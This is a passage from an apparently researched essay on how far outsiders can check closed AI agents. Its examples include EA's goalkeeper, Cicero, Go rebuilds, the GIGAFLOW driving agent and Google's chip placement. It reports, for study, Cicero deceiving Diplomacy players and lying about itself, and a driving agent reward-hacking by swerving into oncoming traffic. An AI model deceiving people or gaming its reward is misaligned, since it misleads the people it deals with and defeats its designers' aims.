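Supporting a game may cost more than storing its recordings, because staff would have to prepare a version that outsiders can run, write instructions and answer questions. The game also runs slowly by research standards. Jelley and colleagues trained their agents on 16 machines with two graphics cards each, and one agent took about a day on one machine. A company might reasonably decline to host a service for everyone because of the computing expense, but that is a poor reason to refuse a researcher who offers to pay it.

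### When the game is the product

Electronic Arts (EA) releases a new football game every year, and *EA SPORTS FC 24* peaked at 21 million weekly players. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent to decide where the goalkeeper in the following year's game should move and how fast. All eight authors work for EA, which has since adopted the method for a commercial release.

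The agent in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) receives 110 numbers from the game engine, including the ball's relative position and details of nearby players. It learned in a stripped-down version of the game that runs three times as fast. An earlier version of the paper explains that this training version lacks the finished graphics but has exactly the same rules and physics. Releasing it would therefore give a rival studio the parts of the game that are hardest to imitate. Sestini and colleagues announce no release of the game, the agent or the training code.

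EA has a strong commercial reason for withholding the game. If journals had insisted on a public copy, EA would probably have kept the whole study private. Instead, Sestini and colleagues describe the training method in detail and list its settings. They also report unfavorable results, for example that the agent moved less smoothly than the old goalkeeper and that extra training on one difficult situation made it worse at others.

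Outsiders can't check the main results. In an automated test of 2,000 shots, the new goalkeeper saved 73.5% and the old one 65.6%, averaged over five training runs. The gap is much larger than the variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be luck. The abstract reports a 10% improvement, but the difference is 7.9 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms.

The test against a person is less convincing. An experienced player faced one of the two goalkeepers, chosen at random, without being told which. The new one saved 54.1% of shots and the old one 48.3%. It is unclear from the description whether the player had 400 games in total or 400 against each. Even with 400 shots against each, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 7 points either way, more than the 5.8-point gap.

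Sestini and colleagues base their claim that the goalkeeper is human-like on the opinions of testers and professional goalkeepers. They used no recordings of human play, so they have no $H$ in that form to withhold. They also ran 344 tests of how the goalkeeper handles particular situations, such as whether it moves towards a post that a striker is threatening. The agent passed 91.5% of them and the old goalkeeper passed 94%. Designers had written the tests for the old goalkeeper, so the agent's slightly lower score may not matter, but readers can't tell which tests it failed.

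Commercial value does not obviously justify keeping those individual results secret. A rival would learn little about the game's physics from a list of situations marked pass or fail. Commercial value may be a better reason to withhold the exact reward formula, because a competitor might well want its weights. Sestini and colleagues describe the formula's three parts: a reward for saves, another for staying near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal, and penalties for jerky movement. They do not give the weights, which they found through long experimentation with advice from a professional goalkeeper.

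Customers can play against a goalkeeper that EA trained with this method, which is more access than they have to the *Bleeding Edge* agents. But they can't run the 2,000-shot test or put the old goalkeeper back into the same game.

### When environments are for sale

Companies that train language models now buy environments. *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo's report for the technology news site The Information, describes suppliers that include startups building copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel, in which an agent can practise office tasks. A newsletter post by the research institute Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report by The Information that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

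Laboratories also build environments themselves. Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told TechCrunch that the work is so complex that they look for outside suppliers too, according to Shafaq News' *AI race fuels $1B push for training environments*. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that one supplier reached a valuation of $750 million.

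A supplier that posted its training environment online would find it hard to sell another copy, and a laboratory that released one it had paid to use exclusively would give its competitors what it had bought. Both have stronger commercial reasons to withhold than a game studio does. A football game still has graphics, famous players and online matches to sell after others have studied its physics, whereas the whole value of a training environment may lie in what an agent learns from it.

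But this value may not last. Palazzolo writes that the startups seem to lack any lasting advantage over competitors. If a rival can soon build a similar copy of Excel, the owner of the first copy has little reason to keep it secret for many years. An owner could release an environment once it no longer sold well or helped improve models. Some owners would still object because they also use the environment for testing and don't want future models to train on it.

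### How MuJoCo became free

Restrictions can end when a new owner has different interests. MuJoCo is a physics simulator for jointed bodies, including the two-legged runner that Henderson and colleagues used to compare random seeds. The company Roboti sold licences for it and kept the source code private. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bought MuJoCo in October 2021 and made it free. In May 2022 it published the source code under a licence that lets anyone change and redistribute it.

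Before 2021, researchers with a licence could already check one another's MuJoCo experiments, so the simulator was never as closed as the research version of *Bleeding Edge*. But some people couldn't afford a licence, and those who paid still couldn't read the code to see how the simulator calculated a collision. Now anyone can read it, and researchers can publish the exact version of the simulator they used alongside an experiment. Access to the simulator's code did not remove the large differences between training programs that Henderson and colleagues found, because those came from the researchers' own code.

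The goalkeeper study shows how useful an open simulator can be to outsiders. The 2025 version of *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* also tests the training method on four MuJoCo tasks and compares it with SAC, the standard algorithm on which it builds:

| Task | Standard SAC | EA's method |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,830 ± 480 | 1,911 ± 409 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,401 ± 140 | 4,552 ± 129 |
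| Ant | 1,253 ± 36 | 1,767 ± 426 |
| Humanoid | 2,059 ± 555 | 605 ± 48 |

EA's method did far better than standard SAC on HalfCheetah and far worse on Humanoid. The difference on Hopper was small compared with the variation. EA's method began with a public set of earlier runs, which standard SAC does not normally use, and this extra data might explain part of its advantage. Anyone can test this by writing the training code from the published description and giving both methods the same data, but nobody outside EA can run the equivalent test on the goalkeeper.

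MuJoCo was easier to open than *Bleeding Edge* would be, because it contains no recordings of people and has no online matches for cheats to disrupt. If Ninja Theory stopped selling *Bleeding Edge* and closed its servers, concerns about sales and cheating would be much weaker reasons to withhold the game, but players would still have an interest in keeping their matches private.

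## Can outsiders test an agent's honesty when the human games it learned from are closed?

In 2022 Meta published Cicero, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with people in written English. It had learned from nearly 13 million private messages between players. Meta released the code, the trained models and some of Cicero's own games, but not the human games. Outsiders can therefore run Cicero, which they can't do with the *Bleeding Edge* agents. Two groups have since re-examined its honesty, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict.

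### How Cicero's messages relate to its moves

Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War and compete for 34 territories called supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their orders at the same time. A player rarely makes much progress without another's support, but promises are not binding and allies often betray each other.

For *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included messages. They trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to predict what a player would write next. This is imitation learning, and on its own it would teach the model to lie where people lie. The researchers therefore also gave the model an *intent*, a list of the moves that the sender and the recipient are likely to make, and trained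 it to write messages that fit that intent.

The old games did not record players' intents, so the researchers trained another model to add them by predicting what a truthful player would do after the same conversation. They did not use the moves each player went on to make, because a lying player's moves don't match their messages. Suppose England promises to support France and then attacks. The researchers' method labels the promise with "support". Labelling it with the attack would teach the model to write friendly messages when it plans to attack.

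To find truthful examples, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) estimated how likely the other player was to complain on the next turn, with a message such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores (*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The 5% is a cut-off and doesn't measure how often people lie. They filtered the data only for the model that supplied the labels. The language model still learned from the lies, but with labels that matched what the messages said.

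In Cicero, a planning program predicts the other players' moves and chooses a response, and a language model writes messages to match that plan. One filter is meant to discard messages that contradict the plan. In a test on 1,013 messages from an early version, experts found 20 that did, and the filter caught 65% of them. Another filter discards messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, for example by warning an enemy of an attack.

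Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 online games against 82 people, who did not know they were playing an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. The researchers concluded that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta also presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths on its project page.

The design leaves room for deception. The planner chooses Cicero's moves only for the current turn, and the later moves in an intent come from a model that imitates people. A promise about next year therefore has no plan behind it. Cicero can also change its plan after sending a message. It makes the move $a$ with the highest value of

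$$u(a)+0.003\log\tau(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is Cicero's expected share of the final score and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would make that move after the same conversation. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.9 for keeping a promise and 0.09 for breaking it. Keeping the promise then earns a bonus of $0.003\times\log 10\approx0.007$, so Cicero breaks its word whenever it expects to gain more than about 0.7 percentage points of the score. An average player scores about 14%.

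### What Meta released

Ecosyste.ms' *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus* reproduces the documentation from Meta's code repository, which gives most of the terms below.

| Material | Terms |
|---|---|
| Code for training and running Cicero | Public under the permissive MIT licence; some tools for displaying games and playing online have a separate AGPL licence |
| Trained models | Non-commercial licence (CC BY-NC 4.0); users must email for a password |
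| Cicero's 40 league games | Public, but redacted and with only the conversations of players who consented |
| Data behind the paper's figures and tables | Public |
| Human games and messages | Not public; Meta licensed them from webDiplomacy |

The figure and table data are public, deposited as *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (52.7 megabytes). Readers can check the published results against the data, but the data can't replace the 40,408 human games that included messages.

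Brown and colleagues say they withheld the messages for privacy reasons. Players may have discussed personal matters, and webDiplomacy removed identifying details before it handed over the data. Under the supplement's terms, only the researchers can access the data, but Meta invited others to submit proposals for access when it announced the work. At least one outside group got access.

Outsiders with enough computing power can repeat the reinforcement learning, starting from the released models. The documentation's example command uses 256 graphics processors. Outsiders can't repeat the earlier training on human games, and the documentation describes the code for that stage as probably "of limited use".

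### Deception in the published games

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined Cicero's published games and reported cases of deception that Bakhtin and colleagues had not. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the agreement with Germany before its promise to England.

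They also describe Cicero agreeing with England to keep an area free of troops and then proposing to Germany that they attack England. In a third example, unrelated to strategy, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and when another player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Intents control what Cicero writes about moves, but they don't stop it from making false claims about itself. The researchers had tried to limit such claims by blocking about 100 words and phrases.

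Park and colleagues define deception by behaviour, as systematically producing false beliefs in others while pursuing some goal other than the truth. By that definition, Cicero's plan when it wrote to England is irrelevant. But they also dispute a stronger claim by one of Cicero's developers, that it would never *intentionally* backstab an ally, and the plan does matter to that claim. The transcript shows the order of the messages but not what Cicero was planning. Cicero's promise was conditional and may have concerned a later turn, in which case the planner did not influence it.

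The released models could help outsiders test Cicero's honesty. An outsider could load the same position and conversations, run the planner before each message and record the moves it selects. Closely reproducing the original plans would require all of Cicero's conversations in that game, because each can affect the plan, but the public files leave out players who did not consent.

These examples show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but not how often. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the 40 games. If 20 of those messages were flagrant lies, the rate would be about 0.4%, and "largely honest" might still be a fair description. Counting deceptive messages in the public files would give a rate, but that rate could be misleading if players Cicero had betrayed were more or less willing than others to publish their conversations.

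When the paper was later published in the journal *Patterns*, Courthouse News quoted Park as saying that Cicero had deceived players "systematically". Meta told the news agency AFP in 2024 that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in products. Meta's statement doesn't address the transcripts. The original paper had acknowledged that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, but presented these as errors.

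### New games with human players

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, used the released Cicero agent to collect new evidence. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero 99. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and told them that some opponents were bots, but not which ones.

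Before each round of negotiation, the players entered their planned moves. They then marked whether each message they sent was a lie and whether they thought each message they received was one. The researchers read Cicero's planned moves directly from the program, which they could not have done if Meta had offered only a website for playing against it.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which supports the original claim about its strength. To compare honesty, Wongkamjan and colleagues built software that extracts promised moves from messages and flags a *broken commitment* when a player's final orders don't match the promise.

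| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' examples, since an agent can deceive people in some games and still do so less often than humans do. But the comparison depends heavily on how one counts. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107, yet the software flagged similar numbers per seat, 1.3 of Cicero's and 1.4 of the humans'. Most of Cicero's advantage in the table therefore comes from sending more messages. A better measure would be the share of promises that each side broke, but the published totals don't include the number of promises made.

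The software also makes many mistakes. When an expert checked 4,792 messages, only 20 of the 39 that the software had flagged were deceptive, and it had missed another eight. It wrongly flagged 19 of the 4,764 innocent messages, or 0.4%. If this rate is the same for Cicero and humans, about 81 of Cicero's 130 flags and 30 of the humans' 98 are false. That leaves about 0.5 correct flags per seat for Cicero and 1.0 for humans, which again favours Cicero. But if human slang confuses the software more than Cicero's messages do, the difference could shrink or disappear. Publishing separate error rates for humans and Cicero would show whether it does.

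Human players marked 5.3% of their own messages to Cicero as lies, but only 2.0% of those to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied more to Cicero because they believed it did not hold grudges. If so, these players may have behaved differently from the webDiplomacy players Cicero learned to imitate, most of whom presumably thought they were talking to other people.

These marks can't be used to compare people with Cicero, which has no equivalent way to report its own lies. They also overlap very little with broken promises. In a sample of 1,611 messages sent by people, an expert judged 16 to be deceptive, and the senders had marked only three of those as lies. Some players had meant what they wrote and changed their minds later. The senders had also marked 72 messages that the expert did not judge deceptive, in some cases probably because they lied about friendship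 or alliances without promising a particular move.

Players were poor judges of who was lying to them. They thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, but the software flagged Cicero less often than it flagged people. A study that relied on players' impressions would have concluded that Cicero was more deceptive than people.

The new games also tested how well Cicero cooperates. Both people and Cicero tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of their attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in only 10.9%. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when the recipient made a suggested move they had not originally planned. This measure could miss some useful cooperation, such as reassuring an ally who already intends to help.

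### What the private human games could still show

Outsiders can also use the released models to test how changing parts of Cicero affects its play. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games with only Cicero agents, in which three of the seven could send messages. In some games these three wrote normally, while in others they sent only messages about moves or random messages from old games. The best of these options gained about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Cicero's strength against copies of itself therefore seems to depend little on what it writes. Other researchers have reused parts of the release. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), for instance, uses a reward model from Cicero to identify proposals likely to be deceptive.

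But none of this shows whether Cicero deceives more or less than the people it imitated. Outsiders can now estimate $f(P,E)$ by running new games, but they need the webDiplomacy games to estimate $f(H)$. The 69 human seats in the new study are a small sample of different people, who played at a different speed and knew about the bots.

A researcher with access to the private games could estimate $f(H)$, at least for broken promises, because the check needs only messages and final orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues thank Meta for access to more than 40,000 of these games but don't report a rate of deception for them. A fair comparison would also have to match negotiation time. Cicero's league allowed five minutes a turn, while some games on the website allow a day, giving players far more time to plan a betrayal.

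Outsiders also need the private games to test whether the truthfulness filter made Cicero more honest. Brown and colleagues report that adding the filter raised the accuracy of the intent labels from 93% to 97% on a test of 194 messages. That accuracy measures how well the labels match the words, not how often the finished agent deceives. To measure the filter's effect, someone would have to retrain Cicero without it and compare the two agents in play.

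Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected about 17,000 Diplomacy messages whose senders marked their own lies, a partial substitute for the closed games. Wongkamjan and colleagues used these messages to train their software. Researchers could also use them to estimate how often people lie in Diplomacy, but the players are not the ones Cicero imitated.

### Coordinating with people in Overcooked and Hanabi

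In a purely cooperative game, players have no reason to deceive each other, but an agent may still fail to understand its human partner. Researchers have studied this problem in Overcooked, where they published the human gameplay data, and in Hanabi, where important work relied on private human games.

Overcooked is a video game in which cooks share a small kitchen. An agent trained only with copies of itself may learn, for example, always to pass on the left, and then keep bumping into a person who passes on the right. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built an open two-player version and recorded pairs of people playing it. They trained an imitation of a human partner on some of the recordings and had their agent practise with it. They trained a second imitation on the rest to stand in for people in tests, and they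 also tested the agent with real people. Agents that had practised with the first imitation worked better with people than agents that had practised with copies of themselves.

Because the researchers released the game, the code and the recordings, others can divide the recordings differently, build new stand-ins and check whether the result survives. They can also compare later methods with the original. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with a varied set of artificial partners, including partly trained ones that played badly. People scored higher with this agent than with one that had practised with an imitation of human play. Training an agent to cooperate with people therefore doesn't always require human recordings, though testing a new method still requires people or a good imitation of them. Brown and colleagues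 doubt that the approach extends to language, where there are too many possible conventions for artificial partners to cover.

Hanabi is a card game that depends heavily on conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few, strictly limited hints. A hint that a card is red may also mean "play this card now", if both players know the convention. The game software is open, so anyone can measure how well an agent plays with copies of itself. It is harder to check whether it plays well with people. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested their agents with a "clone bot", a model trained to imitate people from unpublished human games.

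An agent's score with such a bot depends on whose games the bot learned from. Suppose an agent averages 20 points with people who use one convention and 8 with people who use another. With a bot that perfectly imitated the whole group, the agent would average 18.8 if 90% of the recorded players used the first convention, but 14 if only half did. An outsider who can't see the recordings can't tell how much the result depends on the mix of players. The bot may also copy ordinary moves well but play badly in rare positions, in which case a low score may reflect the bot's mistakes more than the agent's.

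The same problem affects claims about how well a model predicts human play. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which the planning method behind Cicero modelled strong human players better than imitation alone in Hanabi and three other games. An outsider can test the method on new Hanabi games, but needs the original human games to recompute the original accuracy.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for human players on a large collection of Hanabi games. They published 3,079 of the games and kept the rest private. Other researchers can test their agents with the stand-ins through a hosted service but can't download them. Everyone therefore tests with the same partners, and outsiders can train their own stand-ins on the public games for comparison. But they can't check the hosted stand-ins against most of the games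 used to train them.

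## What have attempts to rebuild closed systems shown?

Outsiders who can't run a closed system can sometimes write their own version from the published description. Such an *open rebuild* is a replication, because it uses none of the original code or trained networks. How closely it can match the original depends largely on how much of the environment its builders have to guess. The rules of Go are public, for example, but Google has never published most of the chip designs on which it tested its chip-placement agent.

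### Go, where the environment was public

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, had first learned from hundreds of thousands of expert games. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) recounts that early attempts to copy it failed, and names access to so many games as a major obstacle. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. DeepMind then applied the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. Neither system needed human data $H$, and the environment $E$ was public, so outsiders lacked only the policy $P$ and its training code.

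Several groups soon wrote their own versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs), according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), and beat top human players 20–0. The Chinese company Tencent released PhoenixGo with a trained network, as the survey *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Volunteers donated computing time to train a third program, Leela Zero. These programs confirmed DeepMind's most important claim, that self-play can produce superhuman Go without human games. They could not confirm the playing strength DeepMind reported for AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind did not release the network, so nobody could play against it.

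The rebuilds were not fully independent of one another either. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) points out that Leela Zero at times trained on data from ELF's stronger networks. The paper also introduced KataGo, which overtook both ELF and Leela Zero after 513 GPU-days, compared with about 28,000 for ELF's two weeks of training. In one match against ELF with equal thinking time, KataGo won 246 of 400 games. A rebuild can thus show that a method works with a small fraction of the compute the first rebuild used, though the reduction may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which builds on KataGo's ideas, cautions that the best use of a given amount of compute may differ between Go and chess.

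KataGo also let outsiders look for weaknesses that the original match results could not show. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo beat it. The researchers chose KataGo because it was the strongest public Go program. An agent can therefore outplay people and still have such weaknesses. AlphaGo Zero may have had similar ones, but only DeepMind could run the attack on it.

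### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Blizzard owns the strategy game StarCraft II, but it provides an interface for programs and has released millions of human games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, in 2019. Outsiders who want to test AlphaStar's method have both the environment and a large set of human data, far more than they have for *Bleeding Edge*.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) turns these materials into a shared test, with a fixed selection of Blizzard's recorded games, standard tools and evaluation rules. Its agents learn only from the recorded games. The best one won 90% of its games against an earlier AlphaStar agent that DeepMind had trained by behavioural cloning. Google DeepMind also produced the new work, so it is not an independent check, but others can repeat it with the same games. It also tests a narrower claim than the famous one, because the agent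 that reached Grandmaster was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning against other agents. Beating an imitation-only agent is only weak evidence of whether that second stage worked as reported.

Dota 2, a team combat game, raises a different problem because its owner, Valve, keeps changing it. OpenAI trained its agent, OpenAI Five, over many months, and the agent beat the reigning world champions in 2019. When the game or OpenAI's own design changed during training, the researchers adapted the existing network and continued training it. The agent therefore learned in a series of environments, and someone with only the last one could not repeat the training.

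OpenAI tested its own method by training a second agent from scratch with the final set-up, and the second agent beat the first. This suggests that the changes made while training the first agent were not necessary for the result. It does not help outsiders much, because few could afford training on that scale. OpenAI also let the public play against the first agent for a few days, which tested the agent's strength but not the method used to train it.

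### A driving simulator with an unclear reward

Apple's GIGAFLOW trains a driving agent by self-play, with copies of one policy controlling many simulated cars. Apple's researchers described it in 2025 but did not release the simulator. They reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, worked towards Apple's results with PufferDrive, an open simulator and training program. They wanted an agent for a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they did not try to match every detail. They replaced Apple's artificial towns with 436 kilometres of Tartu's lanes and used networks about a tenth the size of Apple's. They trained each network for 8–10 days on one GPU.

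The tests ran in CARLA, a public simulator that Apple had also used for testing. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction, so a perfect score is 100.

| Test routes | GIGAFLOW | Rebuild, simpler network | Rebuild, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| LAV | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| Longest6 | 92 | 18 | 23 |

Despite these poor scores, the Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, which supports the claim that self-play teaches cars to avoid one another. Much of the gap in scores came from traffic lights and stop signs.

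Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. They estimate that 84% came from a difference between their simulator's red-light rule and CARLA's. Their simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red, but CARLA also penalised a car that had already crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turned red. The other 16% were reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car swerved into the oncoming lane and drove round it.

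On the CARLA Leaderboard routes, the Transformer's red-light violation rate was 2.20, against 0.01 for GIGAFLOW. If 84% of those violations were due to the mismatch, the remaining rate would be about 0.35, still 35 times GIGAFLOW's. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Apple modelled the lights and the penalty in much the same way. They don't know why Apple's agent didn't learn the same trick, though someone with Apple's code could probably find out quickly.

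Sisask and colleagues did not penalize the agent for crossing stop lines, so its poor score at stop signs is not evidence against GIGAFLOW. Apple's description of the reward at these lines is contradictory, and the team was not sure what to copy. In any case, they wanted a car that merely gives way at such lines, because most of the lines in Tartu are yield lines.

They also staged 63 meetings between two cars at a junction. In 59% of them, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, which is the reverse of the traffic rule. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one case. The cars avoided every collision, but apparently by following their own conventions. *SPACeR* (2025) describes poor coordination with people as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, as it was in Overcooked. Even a rebuild that matched all of GIGAFLOW's scores would not show whether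 its cars can coordinate with people, because CARLA's scripted traffic does not behave like human drivers.

### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

The Go programs succeeded and the driving agents mostly did not, but the two outcomes are not equally strong evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a published claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that a competent team with all the original materials would succeed 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. A failure by that team would lower the chance that the claim is true to 10%.

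Now suppose the owner withholds some materials, so that the team would succeed only 50% of the time even with a true claim. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.9}\approx0.36$$

After a successful rebuild, the reader's confidence that the claim is true is 83%, slightly below the 90% it would be if everything were public. These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever rebuilds of false claims rarely succeed. Secrecy adds many reasons a rebuild might fail even though the claim is true, but few ways it could succeed if the claim is false.

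A successful rebuild can support a general claim, such as "this training method produces superhuman play". It provides very little evidence about an exact score, because Hundal and colleagues found large differences even between open implementations of one algorithm. A failed rebuild is stronger evidence if the team first matches a figure that the owner published, since the failure is then harder to blame on a bad set-up. This became important in the dispute over Google's chip-placement agent.

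### Google's chip-placement agent

Engineers lay out a computer chip in blocks. A block may contain hundreds of large components called *macros*, many of them memories, and far more small logic cells. Engineers place the macros before software fits the cells around them and routes the wires. Poor placement leads to longer wires and a slower chip that uses more power.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained an agent at Google to do this. It places macros on a grid one at a time. Once all are down, another program places clusters of cells, and the agent receives a reward equal to minus a *proxy cost*. With the weights used in later outside tests, this is

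$$\text{proxy cost}=\text{wirelength}+0.5\times\text{density}+0.5\times\text{congestion}$$

In their *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues mainly claimed that their agent took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat human ones on power, performance and area. They also reported better results than RePlAce, an academic program, and *simulated annealing*, a decades-old method that moves and swaps components at random and gradually stops accepting changes that make the layout worse.

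These are score claims, and the environment includes both the chip design and the program that computes the cost. The main results were for blocks from TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and Google kept those blocks private. *The False Dawn* (2023), by the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, and a later version for *Communications of the ACM*, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, describe what else was missing. Google's paper did not give the number or sizes of the macros in each TPU block, or describe the human designers' experience or effort. The six hours excluded *pre-training*, in which the agent practised on 20 other blocks.

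Google released code in January 2022, seven months after publication, along with one public design, a processor called Ariane. The programs that calculate the proxy cost and place the cells came only in compiled form, so outsiders could run them but not read their code. Google did not include the annealing code. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) call the method fully open-source. They say that every line of the reinforcement-learning code is public and that the compiled parts are there for speed. They also regret that modern chip designs are trade secrets and that no open ones exist for the newest manufacturing processes. Markov replies that nobody can reproduce the *Nature* results without the private training and test designs. Each side is right about a different thing, since outsiders can train Google's agent but cannot recompute its results on any TPU block.

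### The first outside assessment and Google's reply

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, reverse-engineered the two compiled parts and ran Google's code on designs from outside Google. Annealing and a commercial tool generally did better than the agent. The researchers repeated and extended the work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

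Between the two versions, Goldie and colleagues argued that the first had not tested their method at all. They objected mainly to the lack of pre-training, which they compared to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They wrote that on Ariane, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six. The table lists their main objections and what Cheng and colleagues changed.

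| Objection | First assessment | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Every agent started from scratch | Some runs started from Google's own network, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Too little computing | 26 processes collecting experience and 8 GPUs, against Google's 512 and 16 | 256 processes and 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped too early | 200 iterations | Up to 400, with repeat runs after a failure |
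| Outdated chips | 45 and 12 nanometre processes | 7 nanometre designs added |

The gap in computing power is smaller than it looks. Cheng and colleagues cite a Google paper that recommends the 8-GPU setup and indicates that extra data-collection processes speed up training without improving the final layout.

Goldie and colleagues, who had faced complaints about secrecy, made the same complaint about the first assessment. They had asked more than ten times for files needed to repeat it, without success, and some of its test designs were proprietary. Cheng and colleagues now publish their code and data, although one of their three manufacturing processes remains closed and they report its results only in relative form. They also concede that they cannot regenerate some of the old input files, because a program that groups the cells behaved differently each time it ran.

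### The second attempt

Google had published its own result for the Ariane design, so Cheng and colleagues could use it to show that they were running the agent correctly. Lower is better in every column. A commercial tool produces the wire estimate after placing the cells.

| Method | Proxy cost | Estimated wire (metres) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's published run | 0.787 | – | – |
| Google's agent, from scratch | 0.772 | 0.958 | 37.9 |
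| Google's agent, pre-trained by Google | 0.761 | 0.939 | 55.2 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.804 | 11.1 |
| Commercial tool | 0.946 | 0.745 | 0.02 |
| Human designer | 1.126 | 0.931 | – |

Both versions of the agent did slightly better than Google's own run, so it is hard to argue that Cheng and colleagues had badly weakened it, at least on this design. Annealing's lead in proxy cost is too small to mean much, because repeated runs of either method on another version of Ariane varied with a standard deviation of about 0.010, roughly the size of the gap here. But annealing also needed 14% less wire, which random variation is unlikely to explain.

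The broader comparison covered three designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing beat Google's pre-trained agent on proxy cost in six of the nine cases and on final wire length in seven. The agent did better on total timing violations, which measure how far signals miss their deadlines, in five or six of the nine (the paper's text and its results table differ). On the two larger designs, human experts beat the agent on most of the final measurements in five of six cases.

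The methods differ more in cost. For one large design, BlackParrot, the pre-trained agent ran for 64 hours and annealing ran for about 11. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the agent's run cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

Pre-training did help in one experiment. Cheng and colleagues joined four copies of Ariane into a design with 532 macros. The agent failed on this design every time it started from scratch, but it produced a usable layout when it started from Google's pre-trained network, though annealing still did better. On ordinary Ariane designs, an agent without pre-training took about as long as a pre-trained one to reach a good layout, contrary to what Google had reported.

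The two sides also disagree about the proxy cost. Across 30 layouts, its rank correlation was 0.40 with final wire length and below 0.1 with the two timing measures. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the agent was optimising the wrong thing. Goldie and colleagues had already replied to a similar finding that proxies in machine learning are often weak. They also objected that the first study had included only layouts with a low proxy cost. The second study has a similar cut-off. The objection is fair, because excluding bad layouts can hide a correlation that exists across the full range. But the choice between two good methods depends on how well the proxy ranks good layouts, and it seems to rank those poorly.

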